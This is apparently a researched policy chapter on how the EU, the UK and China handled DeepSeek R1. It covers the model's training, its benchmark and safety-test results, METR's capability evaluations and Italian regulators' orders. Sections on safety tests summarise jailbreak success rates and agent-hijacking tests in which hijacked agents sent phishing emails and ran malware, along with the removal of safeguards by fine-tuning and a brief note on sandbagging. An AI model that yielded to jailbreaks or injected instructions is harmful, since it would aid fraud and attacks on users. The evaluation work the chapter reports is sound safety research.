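# How the UK, the EU and China responded to DeepSeek R1

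## What DeepSeek released, and what it means to own its risks

DeepSeek-R1 (R1) is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. R1 performed nearly as well as the leading reasoning model at the time, o1, from the American company OpenAI. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone could therefore download R1 and run it on their own machines, whereas OpenAI kept o1 on its own computers and sold access to it.

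According to Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025), Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, in 2023, and its parent company is a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Within weeks of R1's release, privacy regulators, cyber agencies and AI officials in several countries had to decide whether the model was their responsibility. Their decisions are a fair test of who in the EU, the UK and China treated the risks of an advanced AI model as their job.

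### How DeepSeek trained R1, and for how much

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English text.

R1 is V3's base version plus reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the model questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with test cases. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple rule scored every attempt on whether the final answer was right and in the required format, and the training method then compared each score with the others in its group:

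*advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over the run its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its working.

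That first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To make R1, the team began with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning again, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 sample answers, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the safety training from that last round, but not the filters described below.

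DeepSeek's release note (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The benchmark results support this for maths and code. Guo and colleagues reported 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for o1, and on the programming site Codeforces both models beat roughly 96% of human competitors. R1 was weaker on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much weaker on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Some outside confirmation came four days after the release, when R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which.

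The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and test runs. It was the only figure investors had in January 2025. In September, DeepSeek added that the step from V3 to R1 had cost another $294,000, which some headlines then reported as the price of the whole model. By DeepSeek's own accounting, the two stages together cost about $5.9 million.

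The V3 figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and data alone that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. The figure excludes what DeepSeek spent to become able to do that run, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

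### Why it caused alarm

On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day drop for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported steep falls at other chip firms, including a drop of over 19% at Broadcom. If a little-known firm could match o1 with a modest number of less advanced chips, investors had reason to doubt that the AI business would need as much hardware as Nvidia's share price implied. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's app went to the top of the American app stores.

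Governments also had reason to pay attention to R1 because the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, partly to hold back models like it. Bômont and Rühlig (2025) wrote in *Challenging US dominance*, a brief for the EU's foreign-policy institute, that R1 called the effectiveness of those controls into question. The case is weaker than it first looked, because DeepSeek trained R1 on American chips, which Nvidia confirmed it had delivered before the restrictions took effect.

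OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but accepted that V3's training data included some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested DeepSeek did not need to copy.

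President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Some officials in Europe worried that R1's success might start a race to the bottom, with companies skimping on safety to get similar models out quickly. They told this to Laura Caroli, who wrote *DeepSeek* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

R1 is now far behind the leading models. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model from September 2026 that handles images as well as text and competes with American models several generations newer than o1. Off-peak, its output costs about a quarter of what DeepSeek charged for R1's at launch. Its weights are free to download under the same licence as R1's, so a much stronger model now poses the same problem for regulators that R1 did.

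### The service, the weights and the hosted copies

In 2025, people used "DeepSeek" to mean at least three different things, which has caused a good deal of confusion about what governments did.

The DeepSeek service is the chatbot that the company runs itself, available as an app and a website. It sends what users type to servers in China. Software developers can also connect their own products to those servers through a programming interface (API). NÚKIB, the Czech cyber agency, pointed out in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) that a customer may not notice that a third-party product connects to DeepSeek's servers.

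DeepSeek published R1's weights as files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It released them under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell them, provided they keep the copyright notice. The licence forbids no particular use and has no clause that would let DeepSeek recall copies. DeepSeek also invited people to train other models on R1's answers, and it released six smaller models that it had trained this way. Bômont and Rühlig note that R1 is still not fully open source in the usual sense, because DeepSeek withheld the training data and part of the code.

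Other companies that have downloaded the weights offer hosted copies. Microsoft put R1 on Azure, its cloud platform, and announced it in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*. Customers send their questions to Microsoft's computers, and DeepSeek is not involved. Microsoft itself treats hosted R1 and the DeepSeek app as very different products. In May 2025, while it was offering R1 to customers, its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that Microsoft did not let its employees use the app. Alper reported that the reasons were data going back to China and the risk of propaganda. The arrangement has lasted, and Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes plans to run a newer DeepSeek model wholly on Azure, with safeguards that Microsoft has added.

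Safety filters also differ between the three. In the DeepSeek service, a program checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If one matches, V3 checks the exchange against safety rules, and the system can withdraw the answer. In DeepSeek's own tests, this cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. The downloaded weights come without the filter. Guo and colleagues recommend that developers build a similar one, but the licence does not require it. Microsoft runs its own filter on the Azure copy by default, but customers can opt out.

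Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, blocked the DeepSeek service at the end of January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the order could not affect copies of R1 that people had already downloaded. A programmer in Milan who had saved one of the smaller versions to a laptop the week before could still run it with the internet connection off. It would send no data to Hangzhou for a privacy order to stop, and DeepSeek could not disable it. By September 2025, people worldwide had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American, which gives an idea of how many copies lie outside any order addressed to DeepSeek.

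Caroli, however, thought that a restriction under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, would presumably apply whoever provided access to the model, and so would probably cover Microsoft's copy too. This seems doubtful. The faults CSIS lists are in DeepSeek's privacy policy, which places the data in China, names China as the jurisdiction and never mentions the GDPR. Microsoft has its own privacy terms and servers, and a regulator would have to find fault with those. NÚKIB's warning covers the app, the website and the API, but explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open models where they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers.

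So a government's options depend on which of the three it wants to control. It can order DeepSeek or the app stores to withdraw the service. It can make demands of a host like Microsoft, which has offices and customers in Europe and a lot to lose there. With the weights, a government needs to act before publication to be effective, and governments outside China had no chance to do so. DeepSeek's press release, published in translation by Geopolitechs as *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, announced the model and the weights at the same time.

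### Four kinds of risk

Officials and analysts raised a long list of worries about R1, which sort fairly well into four kinds.

*Privacy* is about what happens to users' personal data. DeepSeek stored chats in China and, according to NÚKIB, did not say for how long. Days after the launch, security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

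*Espionage and state access* overlaps with privacy, but the victim is usually a ministry or a company with secrets. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. NÚKIB judged it "highly likely" that China would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence, based on that law, the company's links to the state and earlier Chinese hacking campaigns against Czech targets. Bômont and Rühlig add that such fears are not new or unique to China, since the big American technology firms are also close to their own government.

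*Censorship and propaganda* covers, for instance, the chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and its repetition of the Chinese government's line on Taiwan. It is less clear how much of this comes from the model's weights. Bômont and Rühlig say the censorship applies only to the online version, but they expect any model to carry traces of the setting that produced it. Microsoft apparently thinks there is bias to correct, since some of its changes to the newer DeepSeek model are meant to reduce it.

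*Frontier AI risk* means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, a loss of human control. DeepSeek's own researchers conceded some of this risk. They wrote that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone could fine-tune a public model in ways that damage its safety training. Bômont and Rühlig were more concerned about DeepSeek's goal of building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which they thought could lead to systems that escape human control.

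Privacy and state access risks come almost entirely from DeepSeek's hosted service, so a ministry that bans the app from its phones removes most of them, at least for its own staff. Frontier AI risk exists wherever the model weights are copied, so an authority can respond to R1 quickly and firmly with such a ban and still do almost nothing about that risk.

### A test of ownership

To say that somebody "owns" a risk is management language, and AI policy has no agreed definition of it. The yardstick used throughout is this reference's own; no law contains it. An owner here is a public body that has the mandate to assess a risk, the power to act on it and the duty to answer for the result. For each authority that comes up, that gives four questions:

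1. Did it have the mandate to assess R1's capabilities?
2. Did it have the power to restrict R1 or require changes to it?
3. Did a named official answer for it?
4. Did it act?

The word "capabilities" makes the opening question a hard test. A data-protection authority can investigate where a company keeps its chat logs, fine it and order it to stop, and a commissioner will defend the decision in public. But nobody there is responsible for finding out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The authority may fully own the privacy risk without owning the frontier risk, and this is not a criticism of it.

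The definition of owning R1's risks excludes private companies. Microsoft says it put R1 through "rigorous red teaming", in which testers attack the model to find its weak points, and it can take its copy offline at any time. That may be more than some governments did. But Microsoft answers to its customers and shareholders, and its decisions don't bind anyone else who has the weights.

Whether a body acted is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A body that tested R1, found little danger and left it alone has done its job, so a published assessment counts as acting even if no ban follows. Silence could mean neglect or work that a security service prefers not to publish, and the public record often doesn't show which.

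R1's risks may not need a single owner. States divide many risks between agencies without disaster, and R1 raised concerns about privacy, espionage, speech and weapons at once. Dividing them works as long as someone is responsible for each risk, including those that come from what the model can do.

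## What tests of R1 found about its dangers

Who was responsible for the risk of R1 helping someone do serious harm matters less if the model could not do so. Researchers, companies and the US government tested R1 during 2025. It did badly on most safety tests, but testers who looked for dangerous abilities found little that older models lacked.

Both findings can be true, because the tests measured different things. Most measured R1's *safeguards*, or how reliably it refuses requests for help with crimes. A few measured its *capability*, in this case whether it could help people do serious harm more easily than a search engine or an older model could. A model that never refuses can still be of little use to a criminal. Counting refusals takes little time or money, which probably explains why those results came first.

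### The tests of January 2025

Cisco, the American networking company, published the best-known test on 31 January, working with the University of Pennsylvania (Fortune, 2025). The team picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. It then ran a program that searches for a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets a model past its safeguards. The program found a jailbreak for R1 on every prompt. The same attack worked 26% of the time on o1 and 36% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

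After an assessment that cost less than $50, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Another result from the same test casts doubt on this explanation. Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model built without DeepSeek's methods, failed 96% of the time. The test used 50 prompts, so the gap between that and R1's 100% is two prompts. Cisco explains how it checked for refusals but does not say whether any of R1's instructions would have worked.

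On the same day Enkrypt AI (2025), a Boston company, announced that R1 was 11 times likelier than o1 to produce harmful content. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that 45% of attempts to draw out hate speech, criminal plans and similar material succeeded on R1, which implies about 4% for o1. R1's rate was only 2.5 times that of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, but the press release left this comparison out. Enkrypt AI did not say how many prompts it used. If it used few, a handful of different answers from o1 could have changed the ratio of 11 a lot, because o1's rate was so low.

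Enkrypt AI also reported that 13% of its attempts to get "CBRN" material succeeded, 3.5 times o1's rate. The abbreviation normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the company's test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Its main example was R1's account of how mustard gas reacts with DNA, which the company called "a clear biosecurity threat" in its press release. That seems overstated, because someone can know how a poison damages cells without knowing how to make or spread it, and Enkrypt AI did not compare R1's answers with textbooks.

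Cisco and Enkrypt AI both used their results to recommend the kind of AI guardrails they sell. This is a reason to read the headlines with care, but the basic finding holds up. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also from January, found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and that R1's were often more detailed.

### Later tests of its safeguards

INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, and the technology company LatticeFlow tested two of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, with 8 and 14 billion weights. They used COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks that they had built with ETH Zurich to turn the EU's AI Act into technical tests. The DeepSeek models ranked last on cybersecurity among the models tested, which here means resisting attempts to divert them from their task or extract confidential instructions. They were also more biased than average,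 but good at avoiding toxic language. Because the tests covered only these smaller models, the results are weak evidence about R1 itself. COMPL-AI is also its makers' own interpretation of the Act, so a bad score does not mean that a regulator or court has found a violation.

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its own in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It is more informative than the January tests, and in one respect more damning. The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 in all. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe. The team then repeated the exercise with jailbreaks drawn from a stock of 2,232. The shares of unsafe answers were:

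| Model | Direct questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| V3 without DeepSeek's filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, but on jailbreak questions R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. This comparison is slightly unfair to R1, since the American models' figures include whatever filters their makers run, but it is the right one for anyone who downloads the weights. With the filter, R1 did better than any of the American models, mostly by rejecting 87.3% of the jailbreak questions.

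V3 and R1 share a base model, so the rise from 36.4% for V3 to 85.9% for R1 suggests that something in R1's extra training weakened its refusals. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. Cisco's suspicion about the training methods therefore seems more plausible, although the low cost may not have contributed to the weaker refusals.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.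 CAISI also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

CAISI sells no product, but it was hardly neutral. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI's jailbreak figure is nevertheless close to DeepSeek's own.

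### What safeguards are worth once the weights are public

Downloaded copies of R1 lack DeepSeek's filter, and DeepSeek cannot block suspicious users of those copies or fix weaknesses in them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such safeguards, which a company adds when it runs a model, as "largely absent" for open-weight models.

The refusals R1 learned in training come with the weights, but fine-tuning can undo them, as DeepSeek's researchers conceded. CAISI warns in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a newer Chinese open-weight model, that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well these resist jailbreaks. It treats its jailbreak scores as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

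If R1 had scored 26% on Cisco's test, as o1 did, it would therefore have made little difference to a determined attacker. Anyone able to run a model with 671 billion weights can probably train it further or find a copy that somebody else has altered. Better refusals would have done more to stop people acting on impulse, and would have helped companies that wanted to offer R1 to customers. The danger from downloaded copies depends mainly on how much harm R1 can help with when it refuses nothing.

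### What R1 could do

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came closest to answering this. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (5 March 2025) reports R1's results on 76 tasks that it had to do by itself at a command line. Most concerned cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research, or a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. METR timed human experts on the tasks, but estimated the times for 18 that its experts lacked the skills to do. It then fitted a curve to R1's successes and failures to find the task length, measured in human time, at which R1 succeeds half the time.

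That length was about 35 minutes for R1. It was 33 minutes for V3, so R1's extra reasoning had added very little, which surprised METR. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview, an early version of o1 released by OpenAI in September 2024, and well behind the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came out that October. R1 often failed in mundane ways, such as making up the result of a command it had never run. On a separate set of six AI research problems, with 16 hours for each, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile and much worse than o1.

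METR made all its tasks easier than real cybercrime or self-replication, so a model that does poorly on them is unlikely to be dangerous in those ways, though one that does well may still be harmless. METR found no significant evidence that R1 had autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

METR spent less than a week adapting its software to R1, and thought that some basic training for this kind of work might raise the model's scores significantly. Its methods would also not have caught a model deliberately underperforming. But when METR repeated the test in June 2025 with more tasks, it got similar results of 27 minutes for R1 (with a margin of error from 14 to 51) and 31 minutes for R1-0528. OpenAI's o3, released that April, reached 92 minutes.

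METR's tasks did not cover biology or chemistry, where the evidence is thinner. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its own model, gpt-oss, with R1-0528 before releasing gpt-oss's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, argues that because a developer can do so little after an open release, it should ask how much a model adds to what people can already get. Gpt-oss did better than R1-0528 across the tests, which concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had a commercial reason to beat R1, but a higher score for R1 would have suited its argument better, because gpt-oss would then have added less to what was already available.

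A human uplift trial would provide more direct evidence. In such a trial, novices attempt biosecurity tasks with either AI models or only a search engine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites one from March 2026 that used newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

CAISI's evaluation also found that the gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The evaluation's summary presents this as a commercial weakness, but it is also reassuring for anyone worried about DeepSeek's models being used in cyberattacks.

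### The dispute over how dangerous R1 was

Pearl, Brock and Kumar take a much darker view in CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. They accept that American models have made hackers more efficient without giving them new kinds of attack, but they argue that DeepSeek is different because it lets people with no technical skill produce working malware. They cite the security firm Check Point, which confirmed that criminals were using DeepSeek to build programs that steal passwords and payment details.

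Check Point found evidence of real misuse, which no benchmark can provide. This does not show that R1 let criminals do anything they could not do before, and METR's results make that doubtful. The rest of the article's argument relies heavily on the January safeguard tests and overstates what they found. The article says that cybercriminals are 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than other models. That figure apparently comes from Enkrypt AI, which compared R1 only with o1 and counted harmful answers rather than crimes.

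A better reason for concern is the precedent R1 set. It was close to the frontier, and its developer could not take back the weights after releasing them. METR judged in March 2025 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its tasks as the best models of any kind had seven months earlier. If that gap stays roughly the same as the frontier advances, anyone will be able to download a model with the same dangerous abilities as the leading companies' models within a year, without the safeguards.

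Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who chaired the International AI Safety Report, told the *Guardian* in late January 2025 that R1 meant a closer race, and that this is usually bad for safety. He argued that a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful, but has to speed up once a rival catches up and may then pay less attention to safety.

Later events support the argument from precedent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at cyber tasks as an Anthropic model from that February. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was even better at such work, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

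R1 itself probably added little danger in hacking and autonomous action. Less is known about its effect on biological risks. In January 2025, someone still had to take responsibility for frontier AI risk by finding out how capable R1 was and preparing for the stronger open models that would follow.

### What governments knew when they first reacted

Italy ordered its block on 30 January, one day before Cisco and Enkrypt AI published their tests of R1's safeguards. Regulators and cyber agencies that acted in February could read both reports. That month, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) added a test of safeguards in Chinese, using categories from a Chinese government standard.

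The first public evidence on R1's dangerous capabilities came from tests of its predecessor, V3. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), dated 12 February, found that V3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. METR's report on R1 followed on 5 March, more than six weeks after the model's release. DeepSeek's own safety figures and CAISI's evaluation did not appear until September. An authority that wanted to know in January whether R1 was dangerous would have had to run its own tests.

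## Italy's order against the DeepSeek service

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the fastest formal action against DeepSeek in Europe. It sent the company questions on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante did this without testing R1. To act under privacy law, it needed to know only how DeepSeek handled personal data, and much of that information was in the company's privacy policy.

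### From questions to a ban in two days

The Garante wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its Beijing subsidiary. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources and for what purposes, what legal basis they had, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what information they used to train their AI and, if that included personal data scraped from websites, how they informed the people concerned, including those without an account. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to the press release on the request, Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025).

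DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data. Italians who looked for the app in Apple's store that Wednesday saw a notice that it was "currently not available in the country or area you are in", according to The Local's *AI chatbot DeepSeek vanishes from Italian app stores* (2025).

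On 30 January the Garante ran its own check and found that the app had gone but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly serving people in Italy. The Garante's four-member board adopted an urgent order the same day, more than two weeks before the original deadline.

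The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), relies on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a data-protection authority limit or completely ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with data, including collecting and storing it, so a chatbot company under a complete ban cannot lawfully run accounts for the people the ban protects.

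The Garante called the limit "definitive", although it had only just opened its investigation. In practice, the order has no expiry date, but the Garante kept the right to take other measures later. If DeepSeek ignored the order, it risked a criminal penalty under Italian law and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

### Why the GDPR applies to a company with no EU office

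DeepSeek has no offices outside China, but under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR also applies to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU and processes their data in doing so. Users do not have to be EU citizens or pay for the service, so the rule can also cover a free chatbot.

DeepSeek's objection had some basis in the GDPR. According to the regulation's preamble, a foreign company must evidently intend to serve Europeans, and their being able to open its website is not enough to show this. Using a local language or currency would be a sign of that intent. DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The Garante did not discuss these signs in its order. It concluded from Italians' ability to use the service that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered it to them.

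The conclusion was probably still right. Developers choose the countries in which Apple and Google offer their apps, and DeepSeek must have offered its app in the Italian stores, because it later withdrew it from them. DeepSeek also soon began to act as if EU law applied to it. On 14 February 2025, it added a section for European users to its privacy policy, with a table of legal bases taken from the GDPR (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

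DeepSeek's lack of an EU office made it easier for the Garante to act. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company established in the EU deals mainly with a lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main office, and the others have to work through that authority. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act against it independently. The Garante had pursued foreign technology companies before. It fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

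### The breaches

The Garante found that DeepSeek had broken the GDPR in six ways:

| Provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the authority | DeepSeek's reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Articles 12–14 | Clear information about how a company uses people's data | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Article 6 | A legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of data | The policy did not give a basis for each use |
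| Chapter III | Rights for users, such as seeing or deleting their data | Poor information made these rights hard to use |
| Article 32 | Security that suits the risk | DeepSeek stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | A representative in the EU, appointed in writing | DeepSeek had appointed nobody |

Apart from the one on China, these findings all concern things that DeepSeek had failed to write, answer or appoint, and a good law firm could have fixed most of them within weeks. They still matter to users because, as Romano points out in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, people who do not know the legal basis for using their data cannot tell which rights they have over it, and they can hardly give valid consent to a policy they cannot understand.

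The finding on China is more serious, but the Garante gave it a single sentence. It seems to have treated storage in China as a breach in itself, since it did not discuss how DeepSeek protected its servers. It also did not mention the open database of chat histories that security researchers had found that week, which would have been better evidence of poor security.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Garante should have used the GDPR's separate rules on transferring data abroad. Romano thinks these rules are relevant because the European Commission has never recognised China's data protection as adequate. Christakis and Raj think the rules do not apply when a user in Rome types directly into a Chinese company's website. They rely on guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate. They think the Garante was right to choose the article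 on security, and that the Berlin authority, which later relied on the transfer rules, had a weaker case.

The Garante, evidently in a hurry, dated DeepSeek's privacy policy 5 December 2025, which was then ten months away, instead of 5 December 2024.

### What the order changed

The order binds the two companies, but does not require internet providers to cut off the website or Apple and Google to remove the app, which DeepSeek had already withdrawn. It is narrower than the headline of Garante Privacy's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which announced that the authority "blocks DeepSeek". New users could no longer download the app from an Italian store, but anyone with a foreign app-store account could still get it. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, would let users get around any block that DeepSeek put on Italian visitors.

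DeepSeek seems to have blocked Italian users only briefly, if at all. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials of Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, asked the chatbot in Italian how it was and filed its answer. They did not record where they were, but in the decision that cites this chat, AGCM (2025) treated Italians as current users of the website, which it described as accessible from Italy since November 2023. If DeepSeek still serves Italians, it is hard to see how it can be complying with the Garante's order.

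The order also does not apply to downloaded copies of the weights, because it limits only the processing that the two companies do as part of the DeepSeek service.

The order may have done more to change DeepSeek's paperwork. Two weeks later DeepSeek published the new European section of its privacy policy, in which it stated openly that it stores data in China. In late May it appointed a firm in Vienna as its EU representative, but only after the Greek data-protection authority ordered it to. According to Christakis and Raj, European users in January 2026 still had no clear way to stop DeepSeek from training its models on their chats.

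South Koreans had been able to do so since March 2025. DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's privacy regulator that it had overlooked Korean law, suspended downloads of its app in February at the regulator's suggestion, and was back in the app stores by the end of April. Christakis and Raj suggest that it cooperated partly because the regulator had a record of tough enforcement and partly because South Korea may have been a more valuable market than any one European country. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, who suddenly faced regulators in a dozen countries. The Garante could threaten to shut DeepSeek out of Italy, but the threat was weak because DeepSeek said it had never planned to operate there.

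### An investigation with no published result

The Garante opened its formal investigation on the day of the order. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have announced a final decision or a fine. The last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italy*, is the order itself, with the status "under investigation". DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court, but there is no sign that it did, and no court ruling on the order seems to exist. Christakis and Raj reported at the end of January 2026 that the ban was still in force.

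The Garante had also banned ChatGPT, in March 2023, on similar grounds. It lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI cooperated and added privacy notices and a way to opt out of training. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 21 months after the ban, and OpenAI appealed. The DeepSeek investigation has now gone on longer than that without a public result.

The Garante has meanwhile finished at least one comparable case. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the late appointment of an EU representative among the company's faults. DeepSeek also appointed its representative late, so the Garante could probably justify a fine on that ground alone, though it might struggle to collect it from a company with no offices outside China.

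### The competition authority's case over false answers

The AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened its own case on 2 April 2025 over *hallucinations*, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes present as fact. The only warning in DeepSeek's chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. A fuller warning was in the terms of use, which users could reach only by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage. The AGCM suspected an unfair commercial practice, because people might choose DeepSeek over its competitors in the mistaken belief that its answers were reliable.

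DeepSeek did not respond to the first notice, so the AGCM published it in its bulletin in June. After that the company became much more cooperative than it had been with the Garante. It hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing in September and offered a set of commitments, which its lawyers set out in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025). It promised:

- a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and on the registration page
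- a further warning on answers about medicine, law or money
- Italian terms of use for anyone with an Italian internet address
- training in Italian consumer law for its staff
- work to reduce hallucinations, by filtering training data, penalising invented answers during training and giving the model access to web searches.

The AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December 2025, made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the decision when the AGCM published it on 5 January. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and faces fines of €10,000 to €10 million if it does not. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) shows that the authority treated the French company Mistral in much the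 same way, so it was not singling out a Chinese company.

The promise to reduce hallucinations affects DeepSeek's models more directly than anything in the Garante's order, because it concerns how the company trains them. But the AGCM set no target for the number of false answers and no test to measure it, so a breach will be difficult to prove.

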